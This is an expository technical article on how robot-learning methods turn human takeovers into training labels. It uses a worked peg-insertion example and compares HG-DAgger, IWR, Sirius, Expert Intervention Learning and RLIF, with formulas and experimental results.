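# Learning from human takeovers: how corrections are turned into reward labels for robots

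## What a takeover records and why it needs a label

Learning from takeovers is a way of training a robot while it works. A person watches the robot carry out a task, takes control when it seems to be going wrong, corrects it and hands control back. The takeover (many authors call it an "intervention") is the period when the person has control, and its first time step is the onset. The robot's computer logs the whole episode, and engineers use the log to train the robot further.

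The log holds observations, motor commands and a flag for who was in control, but no score for any action. Someone has to decide what the takeover implies about the actions before, during and after it, and record that in a form a training algorithm can use. An intervention label is any number, weight or ranking attached to recorded data because a takeover did or did not happen. Methods for choosing these labels draw on reinforcement learning, which trains a machine from scores, and imitation learning, which trains it from examples.

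### Terms from reinforcement learning

At time step $t$, the robot is in a state $s_t$, which includes the positions of its arm and the objects around it. It takes an action $a_t$, such as a small movement of the gripper, and physics determines the next state, $s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$. The policy $\pi$, usually a neural network, maps states to actions, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$. The reward $r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is a number that scores the step. In assembly tasks it is often sparse, meaning it is 1 on success and 0 otherwise.

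The return adds up the rewards from step $t$ onwards and counts later ones for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward four steps away contributes $0.9^4$, or 66% of its face value. The Q value, in the definition that *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives, is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

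$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a\right]$$

The average of $Q$ over the policy's own actions is the value $V$ of the state, and the difference $Q - V$ is the advantage of an action.

Nobody knows the Q values in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates them. Temporal-difference (TD) learning trains the critic on single transitions. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, a study of how people take over from robots, use the standard loss:

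$$\left[Q(s,a) - \left(r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\, Q(s',a')\right)\right]^2$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is an action that the policy would choose there. The estimate for one step moves towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. If the final action before success has a Q value of 1, the Q value of the action before it moves towards 0.9 and the one before that towards 0.81, so earlier actions also get credit for the outcome. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook, covers all of these terms.

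### From copying demonstrations to taking over

Behaviour cloning, the plainest kind of imitation learning, needs neither rewards nor a critic. A person demonstrates the task, and supervised learning fits a policy to the dataset $D$ of recorded states and actions:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{(s,a) \in D} -\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

When a cloned policy makes a small error, the robot leaves the demonstrated path and enters states where the policy has less data and errs more. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states that a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps, because a first mistake at any step may lead to mistakes at every later step. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, that is 10 mistakes, compared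 with 0.1 if errors did not affect later steps. This is a worst case, but some problems do reach it.

Their remedy, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), gathers the expert's actions in states that the robot itself reaches. In each round, the current policy controls the robot, sometimes with some of the expert's actions mixed in, and the expert supplies the right action for every state visited. The next policy learns from these pairs and all the data from earlier rounds. Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. Extra laps by a human driver did not improve behaviour cloning, because the laps were nearly alike and did not show how to recover from the learner's mistakes. DAgger collected one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off the track.

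In theory, DAgger's mistakes grow in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$ if the expert could easily recover from a wrong action. The improvement may vanish where one slip can ruin the rest of the episode. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the bounds depend on what loss is achievable at the visited states and do not guarantee performance with finite data.

DAgger also asks something odd of a human expert, who has to name the right action moment by moment while often having no effect on the machine. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, warned that people in this position perceive a lag, overcorrect and give worse labels. In their human-gated version the person decides who is in control:

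$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{person}} & \text{if } g_t = 1 \\ a_t^{\text{robot}} & \text{if } g_t = 0 \end{cases}$$

The gate $g_t$ equals 1 while the person judges the state to be unsafe and 0 otherwise. The robot's action comes from the current round's policy, which uses only its own observations, while the person may have more information. Only the pairs recorded while $g_t = 1$ enter the dataset. The policy then trains on all the data collected so far, including the initial demonstrations, and the next round begins.

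Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave between. All policies started from 10,000 demonstrated actions and got up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and one departure, and behaviour cloning had one collision and six departures. Kelly and colleagues caution that so little road data has limited statistical weight, but the learning curves in simulation are consistent with these results. HG-DAgger is still the usual point of comparison, and Teegavarapu and colleagues measured their own method against it in 2026. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes a practical drawback, which is that a correction has no effect on the robot until the next round of training ends.

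### The peg episode

In an invented example, a robot arm has ten time steps to put a peg into a hole. The discount factor is 0.9, and the reward is 1 when the peg goes in and 0 otherwise.

| Steps | In control | What happens | What HG-DAgger keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Robot | The arm carries the peg towards the hole | Nothing |
| 4 and 5 | Robot | The arm drifts to the left, then presses the peg against the rim | Nothing |
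| 6 to 8 | Person | The person lifts the peg, moves it right and lines it up | Three pairs of state and action |
| 9 | Robot | The arm pushes down and the peg goes in | Nothing |

The person controls three steps out of ten, so the intervention rate is 30%. The episode succeeds, but it would not count towards the autonomous success rate, which is the share of episodes that the robot completes without help after training.

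The task reward alone does not reveal the mistake in these ten steps, because the human's rescue still led to success. The return from step 0 is $0.9^9$, or 0.39. From step 5, where the arm jams the peg, the return rises to $0.9^4$, or 0.66, simply because success is nearer. The takeover provides four kinds of evidence for finding the mistake.

The corrective actions, at steps 6 to 8, are what the person did in a situation the robot had got into. They are the most direct evidence, but they are not necessarily good. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. This produced about 200,000 recorded steps, about 40,000 of them under human control. They scored these against a reference policy they had trained by reinforcement learning. The corrections were worse than both the reference policy and ordinary human demonstrations, and the estimated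 value of the state did not reliably rise during a takeover.

The rejected actions belong to the same three steps. The robot's policy can keep running while the person steers, and at steps 6 to 8 it might propose pushing down. The computer records these proposals but never executes them. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a set-up. During a takeover, the policy still predicts the next 30 actions every half second, and the operator sees the predicted path through a headset. When the operator lets go, the prediction then on display counts as accepted and stays out of the rejected set. A rejected action has no recorded outcome, so we can only infer that pushing down at step 6 would have failed, because the person kept hold of the controls. Pushing down is also the right action at step 9, so the rejection applies to an action in a particular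 state and is little evidence against the motion in general.

The robot's actions just before onset, step 5 and perhaps step 4, probably brought the takeover about, but how far back to look depends on what people react to. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the quality of the robot's latest action differed little between steps where people took over and steps where they did not. Takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which progress had stalled or reversed. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) is based on a related intuition that people step in when the robot has difficulty entering a bottleneck (here, the mouth of the hole) and hand back control once it is through.

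Unchallenged actions are those that the robot executed while the person watched and did nothing, as at steps 0 to 3 and step 9. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık counts the lack of intervention as evidence only if the person was present and able to step in. Even then, the approval is mild. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, take it to mean "good enough", since people let pass many actions that they would not have chosen themselves. The boundary with the previous kind is blurred, because the person also let the drift at step 4 pass, and it looks like part of the problem only in hindsight.

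### What plain imitation leaves out

HG-DAgger trains only on the corrective actions. It leaves out the decision to step in, the rejected actions, and the lack of intervention during the other seven steps. Kelly and colleagues did use the timing of takeovers, but not for training. They recorded how much an ensemble of learner networks disagreed at the start of each takeover, and used the later entries to compute a threshold for telling risky states from safe ones. They then used the threshold to assess the finished policy.

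*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to slam on the brakes, when the useful lesson was to stay out of that situation. Similarly, steps 6 to 8 teach the robot to free a jammed peg but not to avoid jamming it. Spencer and colleagues prove more generally that a policy can imitate the recoveries almost perfectly and still do arbitrarily badly at avoiding the need for them.

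Their experiments suggest that the loss matters, though the results are mixed. They taught a one-tenth-scale car to take a sharp right turn, and compared HG-DAgger with their own method, which also used the unchallenged steps and the steps before onset. HG-DAgger reached collision-free driving after 223 samples of human control, compared with 311 for their method. But it settled into a jerky weave, scoring 0.0217 on their measure of jerkiness, compared with 0.0135 for their method and 0.0114 for a human driver. They attribute the weaving to the training data, which consisted largely of abrupt recoveries. The experiments covered only one corner and one carefully consistent supervisor, so the size of the difference is not very reliable.

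Recording what happens both during and outside takeovers is easy. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) logs the state, the robot's action, the person's action and the next state at every step, and leaves the person's entry empty when there was no takeover. Deciding what value to assign to these entries is harder.

### The choices behind every label

Every scheme must specify which steps get a label. Luo and colleagues label only the last step before the takeover. Spencer and colleagues labeled the last 15 in their driving tests, to match how far ahead the car's controller planned. In the peg episode, Luo's rule would label step 5, while a 15-step window would label the entire approach as bad, including the four steps that went well.

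The sign of the reward is also unsettled. Luo and colleagues give a negative reward to the step before the takeover begins and no reward to the corrective actions. Teegavarapu and colleagues give the corrective actions a bonus and don't penalize what came before. Spencer and colleagues allow the first moments of a takeover to carry both signs, as actions worth copying and as part of a bad region that the robot should have avoided.

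Finally, a label can be a weight, a reward, a value or a ranking, each of which affects training differently. A weight multiplies a step's share of the imitation loss, so step 7 with a weight of 3 counts three times. A reward enters the return and affects earlier steps through discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of −1 at step 5 would lower the return from step 3 by 0.81 and the return from step 0 by 0.59, although nothing was wrong with either step. "Reward shaping" is used loosely here to mean supplying any extra reward for training. The strict theory, about additions that provably leave the best policy unchanged, comes later.

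A value label gives the critic a target for one action in one state, so the critic doesn't have to wait for a reward to propagate back from a later step. A ranking gives less information. It can record that lifting the peg at step 6 was better than pushing down, but it doesn't show whether lifting the peg was a good action.

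## Weighting the data by who was in control

The simplest way to use a takeover is to keep behaviour cloning and give each recorded step a weight $w_t \ge 0$ in the loss:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{t} -w_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

HG-DAgger is a special case of this weighting, with a weight of 1 when the person is in control and 0 when the robot is. Intervention Weighted Regression (2020) and Sirius (2023) use finer weights. Expert Intervention Learning (2020) instead puts constraints on a learned cost function. Later methods took many of their labels from the last three.

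### Intervention Weighted Regression

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues introduced Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*. Unlike HG-DAgger, IWR also trains on the robot's own steps. A policy retrained on corrections alone can change a lot between rounds and start making new mistakes in states where nobody has corrected it. Training on the robot's steps as well keeps the new policy close to the old one, so the robot keeps returning to states where corrections exist.

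Robot steps usually outnumber human ones, so IWR keeps them in separate pools, $D_R$ for the robot and $D_I$ for the interventions, and draws equally from both:

$$L = \frac{1}{2|D_I|} \sum_{(s,a) \in D_I} \lVert \pi(s) - a \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2|D_R|} \sum_{(s,a) \in D_R} \lVert \pi(s) - a \rVert^2$$

In the peg episode, the three human steps share half of the weight, so each counts 1/6. The seven robot steps share the other half, so each counts 1/14. A human step therefore counts 7/3 times as much as a robot step. The robot's mistake at step 5 also counts 1/14, as much as each of its good steps, so the policy learns to copy it.

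Mandlekar and colleagues justify the weighting by treating the person as someone who curates a dataset. They start from a lower bound on the logarithm of the expected return:

$$J(\theta, q) = \mathbb{E}_{q(\tau)}\left[\log R(\tau) + \log p_{\pi_\theta}(\tau) - \log q(\tau)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is an episode, $R(\tau)$ is its return, $p_{\pi_\theta}$ is the distribution of episodes that the policy produces alone, and $q$ is the distribution in the dataset. By taking over, the person shifts $q$ towards episodes with higher returns. The last two terms penalize $q$ for moving far from the robot's own behaviour, which is the argument for keeping the robot's steps. Ordinary cloning then fits the policy to $q$, and the cycle repeats. Mandlekar and colleagues chose the equal split because it worked well across their datasets; it does not follow from the derivation.

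The IWR experiments used a simulated arm, which operators steered by moving a smartphone. In the threading task, the arm had to put a rod through a ring that moved if the rod hit it. In the coffee task, it had to insert a pod into a machine and close the lid. Each operator began with 30 demonstrations and then supervised three rounds. Each round ended when its takeovers had added about a third as many samples as the initial demonstrations contained, so every method received the same amount of human control.

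| Method | Threading, one operator | Coffee machine, three operators |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| All steps pooled, no balancing | 74.7% | Not reported |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

These are autonomous success rates, averaged over three training runs. Each run contributes its best checkpoint, which flatters all the methods.

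IWR might have done better only because its better policies collected better data. To check, Mandlekar and colleagues retrained each method on the other methods' final datasets. On HG-DAgger's threading data, IWR still reached 87.3%, compared with 75.3% for HG-DAgger. Balancing the shares helped less consistently, adding 10 points on the dataset collected without balancing but only 1.3 points on IWR's own dataset, well within the variation between runs. Some of the gain evidently came simply from keeping the robot's steps.

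### Sirius and the window before onset

IWR treats everything the robot did alike, including the steps that led to the takeover. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, presented Sirius, which puts those steps in a class of their own. Each step belongs to one of four classes $c$: demonstration, intervention, pre-intervention or ordinary robot action. If $P(c)$ is the share of a class in the recorded data and $P^*(c)$ is the share it should have in training, the weight of a step is

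$$w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

Sirius sets $P^*$ to 1/2 for interventions and 0 for pre-intervention steps. Demonstrations keep their original share, and ordinary robot actions get whatever remains.

Suppose a dataset is 40% demonstrations, 10% interventions, 5% pre-intervention steps and 45% ordinary robot actions. Sirius keeps the demonstrations at 40%, raises the interventions to 50%, and cuts the robot actions to 10% and the pre-intervention steps to zero. IWR would pool the demonstrations with the robot's steps, reducing the demonstrations' share to 22%. Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid this because demonstrations matter most in early rounds, when the robot's own data is poor.

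Liu and colleagues defined the pre-intervention class as the 15 steps before each intervention, because they observed that their operator took about two seconds, or 15 robot actions, to react. The peg episode is much shorter, so a two-step window is more sensible. It covers steps 4 and 5, whose weight drops to 0. The human steps make up 30% of the data and should make up 50%, so their weight is 5/3. The other five robot steps already make up 50%, so their weight is 1. The table gives each step's resulting share of the total.

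| Steps | In control | Equal weights | HG-DAgger | IWR | Sirius, two-step window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Robot | 1/10 | 0 | 1/14 | 1/10 |
| 4 and 5 | Robot | 1/10 | 0 | 1/14 | 0 |
| 6 to 8 | Person | 1/10 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 9 | Robot | 1/10 | 0 | 1/14 | 1/10 |

The window length strongly affects the weights. With a six-step window, Sirius would discard the whole approach, and step 9 alone would carry half the total weight.

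Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut over a column and hanging a tool on a hook, and two real ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. One person supervised each task for three rounds. The baselines were plain cloning with a recurrent network, IWR, and implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns values from recorded data and uses them to weight the cloning loss. After the third round, Sirius had the highest success rate on all four tasks. They report gains over the best earlier methods of 8% in simulation and 27% on real hardware. The hardware figure is much less certain because it comes from one training run per method and 32 trials of each run's most promising checkpoint.

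In the comparison, IQL used nearly the same labels in the form of rewards, with 1 for success, 0.25 for each intervention step and −0.25 for each pre-intervention step. It did better with these rewards than with the success reward alone, but the values it learned still did not make useful weights. Liu and colleagues point out that all the recorded episodes ended in success, because the person rescued the failing ones. A critic trained on such data has few examples of what failure leads to.

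In further tests on first-round simulation data, treating any of the special classes like ordinary robot actions lowered performance. Success was highest when interventions made up half of the training distribution. Liu and colleagues also limited the memory to 500 episodes and found that discarding episodes, starting with those that had the fewest takeovers, worked at least as well as keeping everything. For the nut task, that meant keeping about 15% of the data.

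A two-second window fitted to one operator may not suit another. For the journal version of *Robot Learning on the Job*, 12 students each gave 50 demonstrations of the simulated nut task and supervised 150 further episodes. Their intervention rates ranged from 19% to 57%, and their average takeover lasted between 7 and 24 steps. The choice of supervisor made a large difference, with policies trained on one student's data succeeding between 44.8% and 72.7% of the time. Sirius still beat IWR and plain cloning on the pooled data, so the scheme works despite some variation between operators.

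### What later weighting schemes kept

*DexHiL* (2026) also raises the share of interventions, but with much larger models. It uses vision-language-action models, which are pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its robots have dexterous hands, and takeovers are rare in its data.

*Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses non-negative weights, but sets them by how much progress each one-second chunk of actions made rather than by who was in control. The method builds a graph of the states in all recorded episodes. Edges link consecutive states, as well as states from different episodes that look alike in three camera views and have the gripper in the same position. A shortest-path search backwards from the successful endings estimates how many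 steps remain from each state. A chunk that lowers this estimate gets a positive weight, which is larger for more progress, but the weight is 0 if the chunk makes too little progress or the estimate rises too much along the way.

Unlike Sirius and IWR, this rule can reject a clumsy correction. That is an advantage, since Teegavarapu and colleagues found that corrections were worse on average than ordinary demonstrations. Li and colleagues tested the rule on four real assembly tasks, including fitting a memory stick into a socket about 1 mm wide. They report higher final success rates than with DAgger and two other weighting methods, reaching 91% after a few rounds.

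Their weights also support the assumption in Sirius that steps in the pre-onset window, just before a takeover, are worse than usual. On one task's data, robot segments from this window received on average 0.42 times the weight of normal segments, although the formula doesn't use the timing of takeovers. This also suggests that giving the whole window a weight of 0 discards some useful movement. However, the estimate depends on the graph, where a false visual match can create a shortcut that makes a state look closer to success than it is.

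### Why a weight cannot push the policy away

All of these weights are zero or positive. In gradient descent, step $t$ moves the policy's parameters in the direction

$$w_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

A positive weight makes the recorded action more likely, and a weight of 0 removes the step from training, but neither makes the action less likely.

Suppose that, with the peg against the rim, the policy presses down with probability 0.7 and lifts with probability 0.3. Sirius gives step 5 a weight of 0, so that step doesn't change either probability. Pressing down can become less likely only if another example makes lifting more likely. Step 6 does this, because the person lifts the peg in almost the same state. But nobody demonstrated the right movement at step 4, where the arm began to drift. Training on nearby states may reduce the drift, but the label doesn't directly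 discourage it. The problem is worse when each round starts from the previous network, as in *DexHiL*, because that network already tends to drift.

A negative weight would correctly make an unwanted action less likely, but it isn't safe on its own. With $w_t = -1$, the loss for the step becomes $\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, which falls without limit as the action's probability approaches zero. Training could keep lowering the loss by making that one action less likely, without teaching the policy what to do instead.

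### Expert Intervention Learning

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, had already found a way to push a policy away from bad actions. In their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), the robot learns a cost $C_\theta(s,a)$ and chooses the action with the lowest cost, rather than copying actions directly. They write this function as $Q$, but it is not a Q value in the usual sense, because it involves no reward and doesn't have to agree with the cost of the next step.

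Each part of an episode puts a constraint on the cost, relative to a threshold $B$. Unchallenged actions should cost no more than $B$, and actions in the window before onset should cost more. During a takeover, the person's action should cost less than every alternative $a'$. A hinge loss, which is zero when a constraint holds and grows in proportion to the violation, enforces each one:

$$\ell_{\text{good}} = \max(0,\; C_\theta(s,a) - B)$$

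$$\ell_{\text{bad}} = \max(0,\; B - C_\theta(s,a))$$

$$\ell_{\text{copy}} = \sum_{a'} \max(0,\; C_\theta(s,a) - C_\theta(s,a'))$$

The total loss is $\ell_{\text{good}} + \ell_{\text{bad}} + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{copy}}$, and each term applies to its own part of the data. Spencer and colleagues used $B = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$. Removing the first two terms leaves the HG-DAgger objective.

Suppose that in the peg episode, pressing down at step 5 has a cost of −0.4 and lifting has a cost of −0.1, so the robot presses down. Step 5 lies in the window before onset, so $\ell_{\text{bad}}$ is 0.4, and training raises the cost of pressing down towards 0. Once that cost passes −0.1, the robot lifts instead, even though nobody demonstrated lifting in that state. The unchallenged steps 0 to 3 have no loss as long as their costs stay below 0, so the robot can replace them with better actions, whereas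 IWR and Sirius train it to repeat them.

The first two terms address the weakness of copying only the recoveries. In Spencer and colleagues' counterexample, turning left at a junction always leads to a takeover, yet a policy that turns left and then copies the expert's recovery has no imitation loss. The $\ell_{\text{bad}}$ term corrects this by penalizing the left turn.

The main experiments used the one-tenth-scale car described earlier, in a straight hallway as well as around the sharp corner. In simulation, with a programmed expert, EIL learned from fewer expert samples than behaviour cloning, DAgger or HG-DAgger. On the real car, however, EIL needed more human control than HG-DAgger and twice as much driving in total (1,120 recorded steps compared with 560), though it drove more smoothly. Behaviour cloning still led to collisions after 24 full demonstrations.

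EIL relies heavily on the timing of takeovers, so it needs a supervisor who applies a consistent standard. Spencer and colleagues varied the simulated expert's threshold for stepping in and got the best results from a middle setting. Stepping in too early kept the car from reaching informative states, and stepping in too late gave it little to learn from. In a separate racing game, they used an expert network that often scored similar-looking states very differently. With this expert, EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then stopped improving.

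The method also relies on a short list of possible actions. The car chose among 64 fixed paths, so it could score each one and pick the best. When Mandlekar and colleagues introduced IWR, they objected that a robot arm with continuous movements has no such list. Sirius later kept the idea of treating the period just before a human takeover as bad, but gave data from that period a weight of 0. This works on an arm, but it no longer pushes the robot away from the mistake.

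## Penalising the action that leads to a takeover

Like Expert Intervention Learning, RLIF ("reinforcement learning via intervention feedback") teaches a robot to avoid mistakes, but it also works with continuous movements. It assigns a negative reward to each takeover and trains the robot on the data with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Luo and colleagues assume that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. An operator may see at once that a peg is about to jam but still do a poor job of freeing it. In that case, the timing of the takeover is better evidence than the movements that follow, and a robot that learns from the timing could outperform its supervisor.

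Earlier researchers also trained machines on stopping signals. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) traces the approach to *Trial without Error* (Saunders and colleagues, 2017) and to work on emergency stops by Ainsworth and colleagues (2019), in which the expert only halts the robot when something bad happens. A navigation system by Kahn and colleagues (2020) learned to predict where a user would halt the robot and avoided those states. RLIF doesn't need such a predictive model, and it can also use the steps in which the person steers.

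### How RLIF labels an episode

The reward depends only on when takeovers begin:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the person takes over at step } t+1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every step goes into the dataset, whether the human or the policy was in control, and the policy learns to maximize the discounted sum of these rewards. There is no reward for completing the task. Any episode without a takeover has a return of 0, the highest possible.

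In the peg episode, only step 5 gets a −1. The table compares the return from each step under this label with the return under the task reward.

| Return from step | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 1 |
| RLIF | −0.59 | −0.81 | −0.9 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The return under RLIF drops steadily until the mistake and recovers as soon as the person has control, unlike the return under the task reward. But the final push at step 9 earns 0, and waiting above the hole would also earn 0, so a policy can get a perfect score just by avoiding takeovers.

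These are the returns along the recorded path, and the critic's estimates move away from them as the policy changes. Suppose that at step 5 the critic assigns −1 to pressing down and 0 to lifting. It can learn the 0 from step 6, where the person lifts the peg in almost the same state and no penalty follows. If the policy presses down with probability 0.7, the state at step 5 is worth −0.7, and the drift at step 4 that leads there is worth 0.9 × −0.7, or −0.63. Training makes lifting more likely, and once the policy always lifts, the drift is worth 0 again. RLIF therefore discourages the drift only until the robot learns to recover from it reliably.

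The data comes from older policies and from the person, so the training algorithm must be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions the current policy would not choose. Luo and colleagues used RLPD (Ball and colleagues, 2023) without modifying it. In RLPD, one network learns to produce continuous movements that the critics value highly, so it does not need a list of possible actions. RLPD trains several critics at once and can make many updates for each step the robot takes.

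This choice made a large difference in the simulations described below, where a baseline with implicit Q-learning averaged 43, 38 and 27 points on the three tasks, while RLPD averaged 78, 104 and 109.

### The simulated operator

Hundreds of training rounds would exhaust a human supervisor, so most of the experiments used a simulated one with two separate parts. An expert policy $\pi^{\text{exp}}$ supplies the corrective actions. A value function $Q^{\text{ref}}$, which belongs to a different reference policy $\pi^{\text{ref}}$, decides when to step in:

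$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s, \pi^{\text{exp}}(s)) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s, \pi(s)) + \delta \\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The parameter $\delta$ is the operator's tolerance, meaning how much worse than the expert's action the robot's action can be before a takeover becomes likely. The parameter $\beta$ is the operator's reliability. At a typical setting of 0.95, the operator reacts to 95% of bad actions but also steps in at 5% of acceptable ones. Over ten acceptable steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

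Luo and colleagues found a relative threshold more effective in practice. The operator becomes likely to take over when the robot's action is worth less than a fraction of the expert action's value, typically 97%. If the expert's action is worth 0.80, the threshold is 0.776.

Separating the two parts makes it possible to simulate a supervisor who operates the robot badly but judges well when to take over. As a control, another simulated supervisor takes over at random, regardless of what the robot is doing.

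### What the theory guarantees

The theoretical analysis gives a reward of 1 for every step without a takeover and 0 otherwise. This adds 1 to every reward, which doesn't change which policy is best because the theory assumes that episodes never end. The true task reward, which the algorithm doesn't see, also lies between 0 and 1, so no policy can have a true return above $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Let $V^*$ be the true return of the optimal policy, $V^{\text{exp}}$ that of the expert and $V^{\text{ref}}$ that of the reference policy. Let $\tilde{V}$ be the true return of a policy that has maximized the takeover reward perfectly. Luo and colleagues state that

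$$V^* - \tilde{V} \le \min\{V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures disagreement. It is the share of visited states where the learned policy chooses a different action from the expert or from the reference policy, whichever share is larger. For DAgger, the matching bound has only the expert to lean on:

$$V^* - \tilde{V} \le V^* - V^{\text{exp}} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

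With $\delta = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the extra term is $0.02/0.01 = 2$, and the largest possible return is 100. If the optimal policy returns 100, the reference policy 95 and the expert 92, RLIF's policy is at most 7 points below the optimum and DAgger's is at most 10 below. The paper concludes that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a better policy in any particular case.

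The assumptions are also more demanding than they look. The operator must be right more often than not ($\beta > 0.5$) and must find both the expert and the reference policy acceptable, so that they would be interrupted only by mistake. In the proof, this puts the learned policy's return within $\delta\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of both of theirs, so the expert's and the reference policy's returns can differ by at most twice that amount, or 4 points in the example. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the case that motivates the method, in which the supervisor is a poor operator but an excellent judge.

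The proof also uses a stricter operator than the simulations do, one that compares the robot's action with the reference policy's choice as well as the expert's. In the simulations, any takeover from a robot that is no worse than the expert is a false alarm, even if the reference policy would have done much better.

The number of samples needed to maximize the takeover reward grows no faster than the number needed to maximize the true reward. This analysis assumes a finite number of states and a different algorithm from RLPD.

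### Simulations with good and bad experts

The main simulations covered a robot hand that rotates a pen (Pen), a two-legged walker (Walker2d) and a one-legged hopper (Hopper). Luo and colleagues trained experts of different quality for each task. Scores are success rates for Pen and normalised returns for the other two, where about 100 indicates a very good policy.

| Task | Expert's level | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
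|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90% | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 |
| Pen | 40% | 80.9 | 34.1 | 60.0 |
| Pen | 10% | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Walker2d | 110% | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 |
| Walker2d | 70% | 99.7 | 75.6 | 44.8 |
| Walker2d | 20% | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| Hopper | 110% | 109.2 | 93.8 | 80.3 |
| Hopper | 40% | 108.4 | 103.9 | 40.7 |
| Hopper | 15% | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |

On the walker and the hopper, RLIF's score barely depends on the quality of the expert, while HG-DAgger's falls as the expert gets worse. In the most extreme case, the walker with a 20% expert, behaviour cloning on the initial demonstrations alone scored 44.5. Adding the weak expert's corrections to those demonstrations, as HG-DAgger does, lowered the score to 11.9.

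Copying can still score higher when the expert is very good. On the walker, when the 110% expert took over at random for 85% of the steps, HG-DAgger scored 112.7, slightly more than RLIF's 109.0.

The random takeovers on the hopper are harder to explain. RLIF still scored 103.9 with a 40% expert, even though a penalty that falls at random gives no information about which actions are good. The initial dataset probably helped. Every simulation began with 10 or 50 trajectories from an expert dataset, and Luo and colleagues set every reward in them to 0, the best possible reward in RLIF. This effectively labelled the demonstrations as perfect, while the robot's own actions risked a −1, so RLIF learned from good demonstrations as well as from takeovers. The demonstrations were not enough by themselves, though, since random takeovers gave only 19.1 on the walker with the 20% expert.

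### Whose judgement the penalty carries

The good scores with weak experts depend on the value function that determines when the expert steps in. In the walker results above, that value function came from a policy at the 110% level. The 20% expert controlled the walker poorly, but a near-optimal value function determined when it took over.

Luo and colleagues tested this by changing the value function that decides when to intervene. With the 20% expert, the walker's score fell from 102.9 to 66.8 when the value function came from a 60% policy, and to 33.6 when it came from a 10% policy. That last score is still above HG-DAgger's, but below the 44.5 from cloning the initial demonstrations. Even with the 110% expert, using the 10% policy's value function lowered the average from 109.0 to 78.9, with very large variation between runs. RLIF can learn from poor corrections, but it then needs the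 interventions to be well timed.

A test on a real robot arm gave encouraging evidence that people have that judgement. An expert user watched the arm and could take over by touching a 3D mouse. Each takeover gave the previous step a reward of −1. Training for each task started from five deliberately imperfect demonstrations. In the first task, the arm used camera images to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. It succeeded in all 20 test trials after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes including resets and computation. In the second task, the arm had to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open, and it reached a 95% success rate after seven rounds. The cloth task suits RLIF because it would be hard to write a program that scores how far a crumpled cloth has unfolded.

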